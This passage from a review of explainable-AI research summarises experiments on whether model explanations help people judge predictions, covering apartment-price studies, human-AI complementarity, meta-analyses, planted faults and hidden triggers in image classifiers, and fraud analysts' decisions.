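$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000.$$

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. A comparison group did the task without a model.

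People with the clear two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups with a model, judging by the paper's test statistics. If simulatability were a good proxy for sound decisions, they should also have followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. But their estimates were about as far from the model's price as those of people with the eight-feature black box, even though they reported more confidence in the model. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and the interval around it allows for an effect of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

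Everyone who had a model did better on the ordinary apartments than people without one, but they would have done even better by always copying the model's price.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were unusual. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million. Because the coefficients show why this price is too high, people who could read them should have been the most likely to object to it.

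People with clear models corrected the price less than people with black boxes did. The paper's analysis tables imply a gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with a price of $1.5 million but in the wrong direction. The gap appeared again in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. There it was about $7,000 on a price of $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

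The other unusual apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one. The effect of transparency is less certain, because two results that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report are hard to reconcile. The clear and black-box groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, yet the clear groups' estimates were significantly further from the sale price. The apartment sold for $649,000 and the models priced it at $1.1 to $1.2 million, so any estimate in between gets further from one figure as it gets closer to the other.

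The researchers considered two reasons why people might miss a clear model's mistakes. One is information overload, since a person busy with coefficients may not notice that the apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. Participants had just written down their guess of the model's price. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed it well, so for the unusual apartments, where the model's price was much too high, their guess was too. People with a black box tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower number.

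### Estimating first and flagging the unusual

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve apartment prices before hearing about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate next to the model's price, and gave a final answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used these answers to measure the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the model's price as a share of the gap between that price and their first estimate. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

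On the unusual apartments, people with clear models now did no worse than the others. This may be because making an estimate first forces people to look at the apartment itself. Three other changes could also have contributed. The experiment dropped the question about the model's prediction, shortened the practice to three apartments and showed people their own first estimate during the final decision.

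The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was designed to distinguish between the possible explanations. It used only the two-feature model and never asked participants to guess its output, so they had no guess to anchor on. Half of them saw a red message on the two unusual apartments, pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected the price less, by about 0.35 standard deviations on each apartment. Anchoring on a guess therefore can't fully explain the smaller corrections.

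Participants who saw the message made larger corrections with both clear and black-box models, and the gap between the two disappeared on the first apartment. On the second, a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, the remaining difference was about 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant, so a smaller effect may remain. The result is consistent with information overload, though nobody measured what participants looked at or how much they took in.

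The message works as a remedy only if someone already knows which cases are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find them. This would help with inputs unlike the training data, but less with errors that nobody thought to look for, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the main reason to want an explanation. Asking users for an estimate first doesn't require knowing which cases are unusual, but it takes more of their time.

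The experiments cover one kind of model and one task. Participants were lay people whose pay did not depend on how well they did, and the findings about large mistakes rest on three apartments, two of them invented. The coefficients did help the researchers, who saw from them that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the test apartments accordingly. They concede that this would have been much harder with a black box. But they had a different task from the participants, who priced one apartment after another, and much more time.

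### Can a person and a model beat both?

When the model is much better than the person, there is little for an explanation to add, since the best policy is to accept everything. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that most of the studies usually cited in favour of explanations were like this. These are four of the studies they list, including the apartment experiments:

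| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In each case, people did better with the explained model than without it, but the model did better still on its own. Bansal and colleagues use the term "complementary performance" for a person and a model doing better together than either does alone. To give this a fair chance of occurring, they chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people.

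The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with one task using beer reviews and the other book reviews. Each set had 50 reviews, and the model got 84% of them right. In the third task, participants answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), on which the model scored 65%. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. The largest bonuses for the review tasks required an accuracy above 90%, so participants had to do better than the model to earn them.

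The comparison group saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. This is a demanding baseline because the confidence score already gives people a good idea of where to look for errors. In each set of reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 cases where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. Other groups also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, or explanations of the model's top two answers. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words chosen by LIME.

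On all three tasks, every group that had the model's help scored higher than both the model alone and unassisted people, a result called complementary performance. On beer reviews, unassisted people scored 82% and the model 84%, while people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no significant difference on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people who also saw this explanation scored 88%.

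This null result combined two opposite effects on beer reviews and LSAT questions. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the 1,000-decision example. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people found those errors easy to spot without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

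The evidence on errors is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The model was 84% accurate on each set of 50 reviews, so it made eight mistakes, and it made seven on the LSAT questions. Everyone saw the same mistakes. With a hundred people per group, the study can show how people respond to those eight reviews, but a different eight might have given a different result, as the book reviews did.

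### Better explanations, same result

Poor explanations could have caused the null result, and participants in a pilot study complained about their quality. So Bansal and colleagues added a group that saw phrases picked by one of the researchers instead of by LIME. This comes close to the human-produced baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for. Accuracy did not improve significantly on either set of reviews. LIME's faults therefore can't be the main reason for the null result, at least on reviews, which people can read in a few seconds and understand without help.

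For the LSAT questions, no automatic method gave usable explanations, so people wrote all of them. For correct answers, they condensed explanations from a preparation book. For wrong answers, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument in the same style. When the model was wrong, participants thus read a deliberately persuasive case for a wrong answer, which probably raised acceptance. The finding is about how people react to plausible arguments, which in this study had no connection with how the model had reached its answer. It may still be relevant to language models, which can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer.

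The study also tested an adaptive display, which explained only the recommended answer when the model was confident and added reasons for the second answer when it was not. As intended, people agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. On a question with several options, a person who rejects the model's answer still has to find the right one.

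Participants who saw the adaptive display with explanations written by a person were more likely to call the AI's assistance useful than those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 70% and 57% on beer reviews, and 63% and 45% on LSAT questions. But the two groups were about equally accurate. Like the students' ratings in Hase and Bansal's simulation study, these ratings were a poor measure of whether the explanations helped.

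A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people chose between two options with no AI, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and explanations. The predictions tended to help them, but adding explanations brought no specific further benefit.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against reward, which would explain these results without assuming that people are simply gullible when they see an explanation. Someone given a model's answer can accept it, do the task alone or check the answer. Accepting takes no effort, so people check only when checking is easy enough or the reward for being right is high enough.

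A simple version shows how this works. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus $B$, the model is right with probability $p$, and checking raises the chance of a right answer to $q$ at a cost in effort of $c$. Checking pays if

$$(q - p)\,B > c .$$

Suppose people earn a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer and can catch every model error by checking. If the model is right 80% of the time, checking an answer is worth at most 2 cents of effort to them. If it is right 98% of the time, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent. People therefore have less reason to check each answer as the model improves, even though the remaining errors may matter a great deal to somebody else.

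Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes the AI's answer much easier to check, and that earlier experiments rarely met this condition. In one, participants answered questions about a text, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. In another, participants estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed calories for each ingredient, so checking it meant making several estimates instead of one.

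"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, matching the usual finding of no effect. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that took less effort to understand reduced it more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. The last study measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants, and they valued explanations more when they were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

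These experiments show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but not how often real tasks resemble a hard maze, where finding a route is slow but checking a proposed one is quick. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

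Few people can tell at a glance whether 8,051 is prime. If a model's answer is "not prime" and its explanation is that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can check the answer in a minute by multiplying. A saliency map over an X-ray doesn't let a radiologist check a diagnosis of pneumonia this way, because the radiologist still has to decide whether the highlighted area shows pneumonia.

An explanation can help in this way without being faithful. The two factors prove the point even if the model guessed or reached its answer some other way. A faithful explanation may also fail to help with checking. If Fok and Weld are correct, the deletion scores and randomisation tests common in the field measure something that matters for auditing a model but has little to do with deciding whether to accept one piece of advice.

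The apartment experiments only partly fit the theory. For an ordinary apartment, the coefficients let people verify the model's arithmetic, which nobody doubted, but not whether the price was right. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the coefficients did give people a reason to reject the prediction, yet those who saw them corrected it less. To catch an error, people need the information that exposes it, and they also have to notice it. The flat payment gave them little reason to look for errors. Bonuses alone don't solve the problem, since Bansal and colleagues paid for accuracy and explanations still led people to accept wrong advice more often on two tasks.

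A more forceful approach is to make people think before they see the model's reasons, for instance by making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred could well end up with the worst one.

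Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake by the first standard, but by the second it may have been sensible given what the person knew. If a model is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case and the person is right 70% of the time, accepting the model's advice is a good policy, even though the advice will sometimes be wrong. Most experiments judge over-reliance by outcome, so some of what they count as over-reliance is reasonable behaviour with an unlucky result.

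### Pooled results

Individual experiments disagree, partly because their tasks and models differ so much. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

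People with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The studies that Bansal and colleagues list show the same pattern.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People's accuracy on birds rose from 81% alone to 90% with the AI. On hotel reviews it rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This agrees with the verification account, because someone who can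 recognise the bird can check the AI's answer without an explanation.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on which tasks suit people and which suit AI. The null result supports that advice only weakly, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in task, participants and AI. If explanations helped with mazes and did harm with beer reviews, the two effects could roughly cancel out in the average. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect interactions of this kind, for example between explanations and the type of AI, but had too few studies to look for them.

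Most of the systems in that analysis were classifiers that gave a recommendation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI. The October 2026 release includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate uses much less data, because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It shrank to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments were left out.

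AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, including searching for studies and extracting numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a language model from a different company checked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers describe their own checks as a sanity check and call for larger independent ones. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people working alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

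Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone ($p$ = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They tested many study characteristics one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations were not randomly assigned to experiments, so the systems that gave them may also have been better or been used on easier tasks.

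Even if explanations did cause the larger gains, people may not have become better at catching errors. Suppose the person with the 80%-accurate model would score 70% without it. Advice without an explanation then raises their score by 4 percentage points, and advice with an explanation raises it by 8. The explanation doubles the gain, but it also increases the number of wrong answers the person accepts from 100 to 140 in every 1,000 decisions.

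## Can people find faults planted in a model?

Engineers at a hospital might study saliency maps and report that their pneumonia classifier relies on a metal marker. Nobody can check that report without knowing what the classifier really relies on, and most studies of explanations have this problem. Researchers can avoid it by planting the fault themselves. They could add a marker to the training X-rays of every sick patient, train a classifier, and see whether an explanation leads people to the marker. Other planted faults include wrong labels and hidden triggers, features that make a model give an output chosen by whoever planted them.

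Researchers also have to check that the model learned the fault, since a network might not learn to use the marker. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put every bird in their training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they then showed the network the backgrounds alone, it still predicted the matching animal 97% of the time.

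### Four bugs

Adebayo and colleagues sorted bugs by whether they arise in the training data, the model, or the inputs it receives later. They tested feature attributions on four such bugs.

| Where the bug is | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | False cue in the background | Most maps highlighted the background |
| Training data | 10% of the labels wrong | Maps looked much the same whether an image had the right or the wrong label |
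| Model | Weights reset by accident | Guided Backprop and similar methods hardly reacted to changes in the upper layers |
| Later inputs | Pictures unlike the training data | Maps often looked like those of a suitable model, though the pixel rankings mostly differed |

The result for wrong labels is unsurprising, because a heat map shows a location, and labelling a dog "bird" doesn't change where the dog is in the image.

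The false-cue result depends on which ideal map is used for comparison. When the ideal map marked the whole background and nothing else, most methods' maps had a similarity (SSIM) to it of 0.44 to 0.70. But SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining benchmark, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. All methods scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background.

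### Would you sell this model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted and a saliency map. They rated how ready the model was for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

They firmly rejected the models with three of the faults, mainly because the predictions were wrong, which anyone could see without a map. In the label condition, for instance, the model had learned from completely random labels, a much cruder fault than in the computer experiment, where 10% of the labels were wrong.

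The false cue was harder to catch from the predictions because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the model presumably got most breeds right. The table gives the average ratings.

| Map | Sound model | Model with false cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

According to the paper's abstract, participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. That seems too harsh for the model with the false cue, which people rated 1.5 points lower than the sound model with gradient maps and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad. But with Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher. It's also unclear how much the maps helped, because no group judged the models without them, and seeing beagles in a canyon and Saint Bernards by a waterfall might have made people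 suspicious anyway.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

These participants saw pictures that contained the cue. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on hospital tags can likewise choose X-rays with a tag and check whether the map highlights it. An engineer with no such suspicion has to think of the tag first, perhaps while looking at X-rays that don't have one. This task is harder, and it is closer to what Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations for.

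Some methods only work if the user already suspects a fault. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept, but the user has to name the concept and supply example images. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on the model's error for a given image. In the 2020 study, somebody first had to choose an image with a false background, and 91% of the most influential training images for it had one too.

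Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both tasks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

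For a suspected cue, they took images that contained it and compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue. These are the SSIM scores for the tag:

| Map | Hands, faulty | Hands, sound | Knees, faulty | Knees, sound | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
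| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty models' maps highlighted the tag, although the scores for the blurred background were only 0.13 to 0.35. But the sound models' maps often highlighted the tag almost as strongly, even though those models did not use it. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient map scored higher than the faulty model's.

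False alarms matter a lot when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classifiers rely on a tag, and maps highlight the tag for 90% of those 50 and for 50% of the other 950. An engineer who trusted the maps would flag 45 faulty classifiers and 475 sound ones.

To test whether the methods could warn an engineer about an unsuspected cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and sound models' maps of images without the cue. If the maps look alike, they can't alert the engineer. The team concluded that the methods gave no reliable warning, but the scores don't clearly support this. For every method except Guided Backprop, the similarity for the tag was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. Two sound networks trained separately might differ just as much, but the paper gives no figure for this. TCAV's scores for ordinary concepts did not differ significantly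 between faulty and sound models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and sound models, but finds more reason to think that some of them can help detect unknown cues. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) found that visualisations could distinguish very abnormal models from normal ones but did poorly on subtler anomalies. The visualisations also often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour. In practice, an engineer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare it with.

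### With and without a warning

The 2022 paper also reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned only one of two groups about possible false cues. This time, some participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
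|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. The paper concludes that without a warning, none of the explanations was effective. However, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. That drop might make a careful engineer check the model again, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a hospital from installing it. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both models, which doesn't help people tell them apart.

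*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used artificial pictures made for user studies to compare two kinds of explanation, automatically discovered concepts and counterfactual images, with a simple display of the model's outputs. Neither helped people significantly more than the display did.

### Hidden triggers

Attribution methods can only highlight a trigger if the user already has an image that contains it. Feature-synthesis methods don't need such an image because they generate new ones that push the model towards a chosen class, and these may reveal a hidden trigger for that class.

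*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of method on 12 triggers planted in an ImageNet classifier. Four were small pasted images, four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, and four were everyday objects. Planting them lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little hint of the triggers.

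They gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a pasted trigger and measured how well each map matched its location. An edge detector served as the baseline. Most methods struggled to beat it. Five did modestly better on average, and only Occlusion beat it consistently. Covering one region at a time suits a fault that occupies one region, and Casper and colleagues warn that Occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations. (An earlier paper, *What Do You See?* (2020), had scored seven methods in a similar way on 36 models, also without human participants.)

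A thousand people then tested nine synthesis methods, with a separate group of 100 for each method and another for all nine together. For each trigger, people looked at the method's pictures and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. Using all nine together was slightly better overall, but the difference wasn't significant. No method worked for the style triggers. Pictures of what individual internal neurons respond to helped less than pictures for the output class.

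Even this test was easier than a search for an unsuspected fault. Participants knew a trigger existed and had to pick it from eight options, and the methods targeted the class it affected. An auditor of this classifier would have 1,000 classes to consider and no list of possible triggers.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in which one entry beat the 49%, though triggers based on style were still very hard to find. Entrants could also try to name four secret triggers, all everyday objects, using any method. Two of the five entries found all four. Both compared the faulty network with a sound one, for instance by listing concepts to which only the faulty network is sensitive. The organisers had a sound network because they had planted the triggers, but a hospital that buys a classifier has no sound version to compare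 it with.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the output, and the 2022 study required the cue to move more than 85% of images into its class. Natural shortcuts may be much weaker. For example, a pneumonia classifier could use the lungs for most patients and the marker only in doubtful cases, so its maps might highlight the marker in only one X-ray out of thirty.

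Researchers also tend to choose faults that their tools can show. All three cues in the 2022 study occupied a definite region, which made it easy to draw the ideal map. The 2023 study used triggers that the general public would recognise. Other faults, such as a classifier's overconfidence about elderly patients, have no single region for a map to highlight.

Other planted faults are stranger than natural ones. Few real classifiers change their answer because someone has redrawn the whole picture in another style, so a tool's failure to find such a trigger may be weak evidence of how it would perform in ordinary debugging. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns more generally that results of such tests might not transfer to the real world. The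 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a research programme to detect hidden triggers, treats performance on naturally occurring triggers as a separate question.

I would still take it seriously if a method failed to reveal an obvious tag that the user was looking for, because such a method is unlikely to reveal a subtle one that nobody suspects.

### Searching without a suspicion

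Some recent experiments still tell people what kind of fault to expect. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about a classifier that recognises wolves by snow, then marked suspicious concepts in two image models. The researchers had added some of the suspicious concepts. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), people accept or reject edited images that are then used to correct the classifier. The paper also tests a "teacher" that decides at random, which is a useful control for whether any improvement comes from the judgements and not just from the extra images.

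To find faults that nobody suspects, a method has to generate its own list of possible faults. One approach cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a possible concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the software isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Another approach is to edit an image until the model's output changes. If the edit alters something that shouldn't matter, the model may be using a shortcut, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. The user doesn't have to name the cue in advance but must recognise it in the edited image. The edit must be large enough to see and, ideally, change only one thing.

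*UNMASK* (2026) automates more of the search in text classifiers. It screens each candidate cue using training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it suggests. If the model predicts the cue's label significantly more often for these examples than for examples without the cue, the candidate goes on to further tests. Comparing against a control rate in this way could reduce the false alarms that affect saliency maps. But the method needs examples that contradict the cue, and there would be none if every X-ray with a tag came from a sick patient.

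## Studies of experts doing their own work

A company that pays people to review payments wants to know whether explanations improve their decisions, which a test with a planted fault can't show. The most detailed evidence comes from fraud detection at one large online retailer. A model scores every payment for fraud risk. Software approves payments with low scores and rejects those with the highest, and human analysts review the rest, looking at addresses, the items ordered, the customer's device and the card's history. The model is least certain about the payments that analysts review, so analysts, and perhaps explanations, could help most with these.

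### The first fraud study

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues had three professional analysts accept or decline past payments with known outcomes. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised the risk of fraud and in green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, from SHAP (another feature attribution method) or from TreeInterpreter, which works only on models built from decision trees.

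| Shown to the analysts | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

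Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Seeing the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about that level. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 7 or 8.

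The analysts liked LIME least, possibly because its explanations hardly varied, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them. Explanations of the same payment also differed between methods. LIME and TreeInterpreter had on average less than a quarter of their features in common.

### The same analysts, a different design

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argued that the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' normal work. They ran another experiment with the same analysts and model but changed most of the design.

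| | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Three professionals | The same three |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Fraudulent payments | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Possible decisions | Accept or decline | Accept, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main outcomes | Accuracy and time | Money lost through errors, and time |
| Comparison conditions | Data only; data and score | The same two, plus random and irrelevant explanations |
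| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

The random explanations listed features picked at random, and the irrelevant ones listed features such as the last two digits of an internet address. If these worked as well as real explanations, any benefit would have to come from seeing an explanation, whatever it contained.

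The new outcome measure, percent dollar regret, is the money the retailer loses through the analysts' errors as a share of what it would earn if every decision were right. A legitimate payment of value $v$ is worth $4v$ to the retailer, counting future purchases. Declining it costs $0.8v$ on average, because the customer may pay another way or may not come back. Accepting a fraudulent payment costs $3v$, which includes card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The measure is then

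$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8 \sum_{\text{legitimate, declined}} v_i \;+\; 3 \sum_{\text{fraudulent, accepted}} v_i}{4 \sum_{\text{legitimate}} v_i}.$$

The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign for missed fraud. It adds a coefficient that the text sets to −3, so missed fraud would reduce the regret. The costs are also rough estimates. Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't tell from the data how many declined customers pay another way, so they assumed half, and they agreed on some of the other values with the analysts after the experiment.

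| Shown to the analysts | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
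| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

None of the three methods significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random and irrelevant features produced much the same results as real explanations.

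LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so it could look best or worst depending on the outcome chosen. Accuracy is a poor measure when only 15% of payments are fraudulent. An analyst who accepted every payment would catch no fraud but would still be 85% accurate, which is better than any condition in the table.

The analysts also rated their confidence after each decision. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with real explanations, but they escalated about as many payments. They gave the information much lower ratings when the explanation was random or irrelevant. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this had no measurable effect on their performance.

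### Which changes mattered

Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations gave no significant gain in accuracy over the score alone, and the results of Amarasinghe and colleagues agree on that comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe their conclusions as drastically different, saying that the first study reported a significant gain from explanations. The results do differ on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

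The artificial fraud rate explains one of the first study's main findings, that analysts were most accurate with the data alone. If only 15% of payments had been fraudulent, and analysts had still caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate payments, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations.

On this recalculation, however, explanations still look 6 to 8 points better than the score alone. They still look better by dollar regret too, if all payments have the same value. The advantage disappeared in the second study because the analysts did much better with the score alone, catching 49% of the fraud instead of 25%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that a realistic fraud rate matched what the analysts expected and helped them decide. The analysts could also have improved with practice, or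 benefited from being able to escalate difficult cases. The second study changed all three at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

The time measure also depends on an assumption, because Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every escalated payment to allow for the senior analyst's work. If the times in the table include this penalty, as their description implies, about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by the score come from fewer escalations, and only about 6 come from analysts making their own decisions faster.

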